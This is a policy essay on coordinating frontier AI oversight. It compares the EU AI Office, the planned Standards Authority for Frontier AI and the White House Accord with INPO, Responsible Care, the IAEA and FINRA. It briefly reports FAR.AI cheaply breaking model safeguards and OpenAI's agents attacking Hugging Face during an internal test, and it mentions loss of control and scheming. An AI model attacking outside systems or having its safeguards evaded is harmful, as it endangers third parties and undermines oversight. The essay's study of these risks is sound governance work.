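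On the day the ban began, the Commission used the DSA to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that "undress" people in photographs (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). This was sensible, since a few app stores and search engines distribute many of these apps. The Commission could also act without waiting for 27 national authorities, under a law it had been enforcing for three years. The authorities had only draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until January.

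Small states could share specialists. Five technical experts in every member state would total 135, well over three times the size of the safety unit, but five people cannot cover medical devices, hiring and policing. The Act already lets states call on the Scientific Panel's experts. A joint team paid for by several governments would help more, because its members would be permanent staff and could move to whichever country had the hardest case.

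### The Code of Practice

The AI Office also coordinates. Before it could compel anyone, it spent a year bringing together companies, researchers and civil society groups to develop the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in summer 2025. Independent experts drafted the code over several rounds of comments. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, set out how developers can meet their duties under the Act.

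Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with its duties. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. X, whose AI models come from xAI, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

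Meta signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information but not the EU's Code, even though the Forum has no legal power and the Code has a law behind it. The Forum's agreement is entirely voluntary, whereas the Code describes how to meet legal duties, so Meta had more to lose by signing the Code.

Companies' later conduct is better evidence than their signatures. By May 2026 the Forum had still not arranged to share its information with governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents to the AI Office because the Act requires it. The reports were incomplete, but Virkkunen could ask for more and threaten proceedings, which the Forum cannot do. The legal power clearly achieved something here that convening alone had not.

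The evidence on safeguards is less encouraging. Google and X had signed the Code's safety chapter before FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards on Google's and xAI's models. The companies signed during a year when the Office could not check or punish anyone, and Mätzler, who dealt with the Office for developers, describes its approach in that period as very cooperative. The distant prospect of a fine did not ensure that their safeguards would work.

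The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders gave a reason this could continue. The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. A developer that expects an evaluator to rerun its tests has much more reason to report the results accurately, and the Office would not need to rerun every test. A small unit could check a few models each year, chosen without warning, once its test environments work.

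The requests sent in August to more than 30 companies are a clearer test of whether legal power makes a difference. Those companies had ignored both the duty to publish a training summary and the invitation to talk. If most of them publish a summary within a few months of receiving a formal letter, the power to compel will have worked after a year of invitations failed. The result will be easy to check because the summaries must be public.

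## How coordination bodies in other industries gained the power to act

The EU wrote the AI Office's powers into law before the Office had done much. Bodies in some older industries started with little more than an agreement to cooperate, and gained the means to inspect plants, pay for new machinery or put a member's insurance at risk. Four have records long enough to judge:

- the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies set up to improve safety at their reactors;
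- Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety and environmental programme;
- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites;
- the Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to an early account from the National Academies, an industry committee recommended that the utilities create an institute as a long-term solution to the problems of running plants. The utilities reasoned that one company's accident could ruin all of them, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began work that year.

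INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives the institute's 2007 budget as $81.6 million, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member runs. That averages about $3 million for each of its 27 members, as much as the Frontier Model Forum received from all its members together in its second year. INPO had about 360 staff, some on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and in 2006 the industry also sent more than 600 people for short assignments.

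Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has joined, and membership means letting inspectors in. An evaluation goes roughly as follows:

1. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits the plant. Some of them work for other utilities. They stay for two weeks, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.
2. The team watches the staff at work, including in a simulator of the control room, and compares what it sees with objectives that often go beyond the legal requirements.
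3. At the end it privately gives the utility's chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety).
4. The utility commits to specific corrections, and later teams check whether they worked.

That is 150 to 200 working days at one plant. METR's three investigators spent at most 18 at OpenAI.

INPO's board consists of utility executives, and the Frontier Model Forum is also run by its members' employees, so that arrangement alone cannot explain why the Forum inspects nobody. But 12 of INPO's 14 directors in 2007 were chief executives, while most of the Forum's directors hold policy posts. Chief executives can commit money and staff immediately. They also feel peer pressure, which Reliabilityweb credits with some of the industry's improvement. Since at least 1983, INPO has compiled indicators on each station for the chief executives' annual workshop,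 and a manager whose plant does badly has to face people whose businesses it endangers.

If a member utility will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive, then if necessary to its board. The last step is to suspend membership, which INPO had never needed to do by 2007. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer can read INPO's evaluation reports, and Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

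Besides the insurer, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close a plant. INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The paper quotes the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

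### Did INPO make reactors safer?

By INPO's figures, a typical American nuclear plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

These are large improvements, but every American operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the utilities had strong commercial reasons to improve. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the rise from 63% to 91% amounts to about 2.5 million extra megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $100 million at $40 each. Camacho cites 1998 modelling research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's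 work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. This is some evidence that INPO contributed to the improvements.

INPO also missed corrosion that had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Workers discovered it in 2002, after the plant had been an INPO member for more than 20 years. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and recommended changes, and its teams reviewed how every American station responded. An association that only published guidance could have made the same recommendations but not checked whether stations followed them.

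INPO's influence over the industry is now less secure. Dozens of new companies want to build small reactors, and Camacho found that only one of the nine in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee such reactors. The start-ups were founded after the Three Mile Island accident, and most have no plant whose output INPO could improve.

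The NRC plans fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's own safety culture and called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO is persuasive partly because the NRC might step in, so a weaker NRC would probably weaken INPO too.

### The chemical industry's code

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program was a similar idea without the inspectors. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably. The industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members fund the association and pay their own costs of following the code.

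The code contained more than 100 management practices on topics such as emergency planning, waste and suppliers. It told companies to work on reducing waste but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association. When King and Lenox studied the association, it had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the code, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke membership on paper, but antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

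King and Lenox asked whether a programme like Responsible Care could work through embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good practice. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database where American factories have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

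The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of one can do far more harm than a pound of another. Each chemical's weight was the inverse of the amount whose accidental release a company must report to the government. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and compared the plant with that estimate:

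*relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions*

*relative improvement = this year's relative emissions − next year's relative emissions*

Suppose emissions at similar plants fall from 100 units to 90 in a year, while one plant's emissions fall from 130 to 115. That plant has cut its emissions by 15 units, but its emissions relative to similar plants have fallen by only 5, from 30 to 25. (The researchers also put the differences on a common scale, which this example leaves out.) The method keeps a company from getting credit for a trend that the whole industry shares.

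Companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier. The safe conclusion is only that the study found no sign of a benefit.

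The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members.

### Accidents, audits and reputations

The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, when the code still had no compulsory outside checks. Its main method, which corrects for the kind of company that joins, suggests that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, puts the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the lower estimate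 implies savings of $180 million a year.

Accidents and emissions probably differ because accidents harm the company itself, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. An explosion wrecks the plant and stops production, so a manager who learns at an association meeting how to prevent one has a strong reason to do it.

In 2005 Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says his research with Lenox helped bring this about, and he also mentions new ways of disciplining companies that fall short. He was optimistic about the effect, but the supporting study he cites appeared in 2005, so it could not have measured the effects of compulsory certification.

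Two later studies measured the effect of third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

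A likely reason is that the certifiers checked for programmes rather than results. If a code requires a company to have a programme for reducing waste, an auditor can confirm that the programme exists even if the company produces as much waste as before. AI audits could easily have the same problem, because a frontier developer usually writes the safety policy it would be audited against. If that policy is lax, the developer could comply with it fully and its model would still be unsafe.

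The association's own recent figures are mixed. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) counts nearly 1,200 plants that undergo outside audits and reports large cuts in sulphur and nitrogen emissions. It also reports a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, but notes that 14% more plants reported them. Without a comparison with similar plants outside the programme, these figures can't show what Responsible Care itself achieved.

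Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after a major crisis in the industry, one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies, and that this harm shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. The evidence that Responsible Care protected its members' reputations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced air pollution. An AI industry association might likewise reassure investors and politicians for years before anyone could tell whether its members' models were safer.

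### Two kinds of money at the IAEA

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to check that states did not divert it to weapons. Its two main kinds of income roughly correspond to those two purposes.

The IAEA pays for most inspections from its regular budget, which is funded by assessed contributions that every member owes under a fixed scale. According to the IAEA, the operating part of this budget was €435.8 million for 2025, or 58% of the agency's total resources. Technical aid, such as help with radiotherapy or crop breeding, comes from a separate fund that relies on voluntary contributions. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), published by VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on nuclear disarmament, traces this division to the agency's first years.

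Assessed contributions let the agency inspect a state even if that state's allies would never have donated for the visit. Voluntary contributions can grow quickly when donors like a project, but a hospital cannot rely on them for long-term plans. They also help fund inspections and nuclear security. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* says that nuclear security relies on them too heavily, and stresses that inspections are a legal obligation which the agency must have the money to meet.

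Members have made the IAEA's regular budget less reliable than a formula suggests by freezing it for long periods, so inflation cut its value while the number of sites grew. Some governments then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an APLN opinion column. This let the richest members choose priorities that all members would have decided together under a fixed formula.

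Many members also pay late. Contributions are due within 30 days of the agency's request, or on the first day of the financial year if that is later. Yet €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of the total, remained unpaid, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. The unpaid amount would cover about three and a half months of operations. In June 2026 the agency had only enough cash to last until mid-August, and more than half its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid for the year, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

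### Inspectors without a sanction of their own

The IAEA's right of access comes from agreements that states sign, in most cases because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to. Inspectors measure nuclear material, check it against the state's records and install cameras and seals. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to sign it.

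The IAEA cannot punish a state, but its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. In Iran's case, the Security Council ordered the country in 2006 to give the agency the access it requested, and in 2010 told it again to comply fully. An IAEA (2026) board document still cited both resolutions. In June 2026 the agency's director general told the board that conflict in the region had damaged the inspection system (IAEA, 2026).

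It is hard to measure what the agency has achieved. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, but most of the others probably never wanted them. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty. North Korea is more instructive. Inspectors found in 1992 that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples, but it later announced that it was leaving the treaty and tested a weapon in 2006, because nobody who could have stopped it was willing to accept the consequences of doing so.

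### Paying poorer countries to stop

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. China and India held back because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which met that objection.

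Richer countries pay into the Fund in proportions based on the UN's scale of assessments, and they negotiate the total every three years. For 2024 to 2026 it was $965 million, or about $320 million a year. A committee with seven members from richer countries and seven from poorer ones approves projects. The Fund has only a small secretariat. Three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the project work, such as helping a refrigerator factory replace its equipment. Because the committee sets terms and can hold back money, this arrangement is closer to delegation than to orchestration.

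The Fund pays the extra cost of switching away from the controlled chemicals, so a factory owner does not lose money by complying. On large projects it releases money in instalments, after an independent check that the country has used less of the chemical. A country that misses its target can lose the next instalment. The Protocol also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gave reluctant governments another reason to join, and eventually every UN member did.

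The world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Protocol controls, and poorer countries had stopped making nearly all CFCs by 2010. The Fund was only partly responsible, because richer countries made their own cuts without its money and large chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

The result is also unusually easy to check, because air sampling can reveal a breach without anyone entering a factory. In 2018 scientists who sample the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

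### Conditions that recur

| Condition | Cases that support it | Cases that cut against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assured income | INPO's dues pay for regular inspections, and the Fund's three-year budgets let countries plan | The chemical association had steady dues but inspected nobody, and the IAEA inspects although members pay late |
| Right of access | INPO and the IAEA have found faults that the operators or governments had not reported | Audits brought no measurable gain in Responsible Care |
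| A credible sanction, often in someone else's hands | INPO has the insurer and the NRC behind it, and the Protocol has a trade ban | Chemical accidents fell without one, and Security Council sanctions did not settle the dispute with Iran |
| A shared shock | Three Mile Island led to INPO, and the ozone hole hastened the Protocol | Bhopal led to a code with no outside checks |
| Compliance that pays | Utilities earn more from reliable plants, and the Fund covers factories' extra costs | Protecting a shared reputation did not cut members' emissions |

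Responsible Care is the most useful case for separating these conditions. It had an established association, regular meetings and a shock at least as severe as INPO's, but it had no inspectors or sanction, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Most likely, money and a shock can create a body, but the body needs access and a sanction to change what a reluctant member does.

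The right to inspect members did not fix Responsible Care by itself, though. That right is much less useful when the inspected company chooses its own target. The other three bodies measure members against something the member doesn't control, such as the performance of the best plants, a quantity of uranium or a country's use of a chemical.

King's list of what makes self-regulation work starts with a sanction, then impartial checks and a forum where members can revise the rules. King and Lenox think "informed outsiders" should apply the sanction, since an association faces legal limits on punishing its members and may favour some over others. INPO comes close to this by sharing its information with an insurer and a regulator. Some bodies can impose sanctions themselves. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for example, can bar American stockbrokers, but only under a federal mandate.

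The split between public and private auditors that Stein and colleagues studied can also shift over time. INPO's power grew because the NRC found its work useful. INPO began by visiting plants, added ratings a few years later and took charge of a national training academy in 1985. A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated some authority over training to INPO.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

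Having few members may make it easier for a coordination body to reach agreement but harder to discipline a member. King and Lenox note the standard argument from collective action theory that small groups cooperate more easily because one or two members may gain enough to carry most of the cost. By that argument, the Frontier Model Forum, with six members, should find agreement easier than INPO did. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas regulation had reduced competition among the electricity companies, so a utility lost little by showing another how it ran a reactor. Suspending one of the Forum's six members would also cost it a sixth of its income if fees are equal, and the suspended company could go on selling its models.

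American reactor operators must carry insurance, so a body that influences insurers, as INPO does, can put pressure on every operator. Frontier AI developers have no such duty, and no insurer plays a similar role in AI. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, but insurers might refuse to cover a loss of control over an AI system.

The speed of AI development is a more serious difficulty. INPO visits a plant about every two years because a reactor changes little in that time. At its present pace, the UK institute would test about 24 models between two such visits. INPO's trouble with small reactors suggests that standards built around one mature design are hard to apply to other designs, even within the same industry.

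The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on decades-old international organisations may underestimate how much global governance has changed, since states now often prefer to extend existing arrangements. The IAEA is also an imperfect precedent because it tracks uranium, which is scarce and hard to hide in quantity, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Advanced chips are more like uranium, but counting them does not show what anyone has trained on them.

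Above all, the older bodies could measure results. Emergency shutdowns could be counted, and scientists could detect CFCs in the air far from any factory. As Cotra objected, loss of control has no such agreed measure. Until it does, an AI version of INPO could rate how well a company guards its systems and responds to incidents, but its rating of the model itself would be much less reliable.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law had made factories report their emissions from 1987, two years before the programme began. They doubted that the same test would be possible in most other industries. AI has no such public record. A law that made developers report incidents and unrepaired faults in a standard public form would be useful even before anyone agreed on how to test for scheming, because researchers could at least compare companies that join a voluntary programme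 with those that stay out.

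## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the White House Accord

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can bar stockbrokers under a federal mandate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea and are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have no federal mandate or supervisor. Five days after their plan became public, President Trump and six companies signed a separate, voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

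### How the plan lost its supervisor

Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money because the organisation would have to hire world-class specialists and run large-scale tests. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This seems to be the firmest public statement from any of the three companies.

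The remaining details come mostly from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the federal plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

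The founders had asked for a supervisor, which is evidence against the suspicion that they designed the Authority to keep the government out, but their request does not make the unsupervised version any stronger.

As of early December 2026, the Authority was apparently still a plan. None of the founders appears to have announced a launch, budget, staff size or list of members. In September their working group was discussing possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list. On 3 December the companies that signed the Accord agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum. This is indirect evidence that the Authority was not yet open, since it would have been an obvious place to do this.

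### What the Authority would do

李 lists four planned tasks:

- support outside testing of frontier models before their release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made voluntarily;
- accredit independent auditors and audit organisations.

Most of this is standard-setting. The third task could change companies' conduct fairly quickly. For example, a developer that has promised "rigorous testing" can currently decide for itself what that means, but a common definition would let outsiders see when it fell short.

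Accreditation would address the shortage of recognised AI auditors, but it would create conflicts of interest. For example, the working group considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a scientific adviser. She is well qualified, but the Authority might accredit METR, so she would have to stay out of that decision.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some of its members doubted that CAISSI, the federal testing centre, had enough resources to test increasingly complex models, and wanted to add to the tests it runs. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

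The founders could easily afford a testing body. If each paid $25 million a year, the $75 million total would be 25 times the Frontier Model Forum's second-year revenue and more than seven times CAISSI's appropriation. But the Authority would then test the products of the companies that paid its staff. It would be safer for the founders to pay into a common pool like the one in the Gujarat pollution experiment, which they could set up without a new law.

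### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and spends over $1 billion a year. It took its present form in 2007, but its authority goes back to federal laws of the 1930s. A firm that breaks its rules faces the following process:

1. FINRA writes a rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, approves it.
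2. FINRA's examiners visit the firm and can demand its records and question its staff.
3. If they find a serious breach, FINRA can bring a disciplinary case before a hearing panel.
4. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or bar individual brokers from the industry.
5. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Expulsion is a severe penalty because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm has to stop doing that business. The planned Authority would have few of these features.

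| Feature | FINRA | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public | Rules undecided, and no law requires anyone to join |
| Income | Members' fees, which rise with their revenue, staff and trading | Probably industry money, but the amount is unknown |
| Examination | Regular visits, with a right to records | Outside testers, and possibly its own |
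| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Federal oversight | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None |

Industry funding is therefore the only feature the Authority looks likely to share with FINRA. The founders could add some of the others by contract, for instance by giving examiners access to their records and letting the Authority publish breaches or impose fines. But a company could still leave when the contract ended and keep selling its models.

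Federal supervision also protects the firms that FINRA disciplines. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without prior government review. If Congress gave the AI Authority the power to impose real penalties, Congress would have to provide a similar review.

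FINRA's record also shows the risk of a narrow scope. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, over which they had no jurisdiction. The SEC did have jurisdiction and also missed the fraud. An AI authority could leave a similar gap if it concentrated on testing before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so rules about what companies do with unreleased models may matter just as much.

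### What six companies signed at the White House

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord with Trump on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not hack into systems;
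- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps "into laws or regulations" later.

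The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each of the six companies could hire a different auditor to check a different set of controls.

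The Accord is weaker than the federal body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted, and probably easier to accept for that reason. Zuckerberg, whose opposition had helped to stall that body, called the Accord "a significant positive step". Meta and Nvidia had resisted having an outside organisation judge them, but under the Accord each company chooses its own auditor.

The Accord could still improve safety at some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given METR's staff access, so they had less to change. Bringing in a competent outside evaluator for the first time would be a considerable improvement for xAI, whose safeguards FAR.AI had cheaply broken. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not signatories.

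### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

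At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The planned Authority intends to write incident-reporting rules too. Two reporting systems could work if both accepted the same form, but the government and the founders would have to agree on that form.

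The Force is a coordination body, but its members have considerable power in their other jobs. The administration had already used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market, and federal departments are large customers for AI, so a company that ignored the Accord might expect trouble. But nobody has published what would count as ignoring it or what the consequences would be, so a company could be punished or spared because of its politics. FINRA publishes its rules and allows appeals largely to prevent this.

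### The deadlines

On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, which it owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement on the results.

| By | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
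| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies "agreed" to the team and the auditor and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they will only "aim" to hold the committee's meeting by the end of January. Some news reports blurred these distinctions.

The auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. An auditor could use that month to advise a company on its draft standards, but it would then be auditing its own advice. The companies' boards should also ask who drafted the standards, or the audits could be as weak as Responsible Care's.

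Standards for the audits do not exist yet either. The signatories stressed the need for them and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). This expands the Forum's role, although Nvidia and xAI are not among its six members.

The deadlines make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary agreements. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor. A company that refuses has either missed the deadline or is withholding a fact the public needs to judge the auditor's independence.

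### What rivals may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, to fix prices or limit output, for example, as illegal almost automatically. For most technical standards, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

A common format for reporting incidents would probably pass antitrust review easily. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train a larger model for six months, a court might well see that as an agreement to limit output and might reject it despite a good motive. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the justices refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

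The pace of development is therefore the most difficult subject for AI developers to discuss with one another. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Hassabis and Elon Musk, supported a slowdown. Any of their companies may lawfully slow down on its own. But if several slowed down together after private talks, a customer who wanted a better model could argue in court that they had agreed to do so.

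Enforcing a safety standard on outsiders would also be risky. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of the computing power that smaller developers use. If they jointly refused to serve a developer that broke the Authority's rules, the refusal would hurt far more than losing a membership, and the developer could sue them, alleging an illegal boycott.

Federal supervision protects FINRA from much of this. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's close oversight of FINRA's predecessor shielded the supervised conduct from antitrust law. When the AI companies gave up on federal oversight, they also lost their best legal protection for strict joint rules.

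The Accord hardly changes this, because a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary agreement. In the 1930s American oil companies jointly bought up surplus petrol to support its price. They argued that federal officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity. The Justice Department might choose not to sue AI companies over standards that Trump had encouraged, but competitors and customers could still sue, and collect three times their losses if they won.

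The four commitments mostly avoid the problem, since each company can run its own controls and hire its own auditor without agreeing on anything with a rival. The risk begins when the companies meet to write common standards. Three existing laws or procedures could reduce it:

- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its letter does not stop anyone else from suing.
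- A law of 2004 limits damages against standards bodies to actual losses if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, which gives the companies a defence in antitrust cases.

The Defense Production Act is the most promising route for an agreement on pace, because the attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would work. The Act would also bring back a government supervisor. For ordinary safety standards, the 2004 law may be enough, and its conditions would also help answer the Authority's critics.

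### Who writes the rules

Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the founders, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reported.

His worry has a precedent. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the American electrical code, arguing that plastic was a fire hazard. They and their allies signed up 230 new members of the association that wrote the code, and the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court decided that the steel-pipe makers were not immune from the plastic-pipe maker's antitrust suit. The Authority's founders could write the rules before anyone else joined, so they would not need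 to pack a meeting.

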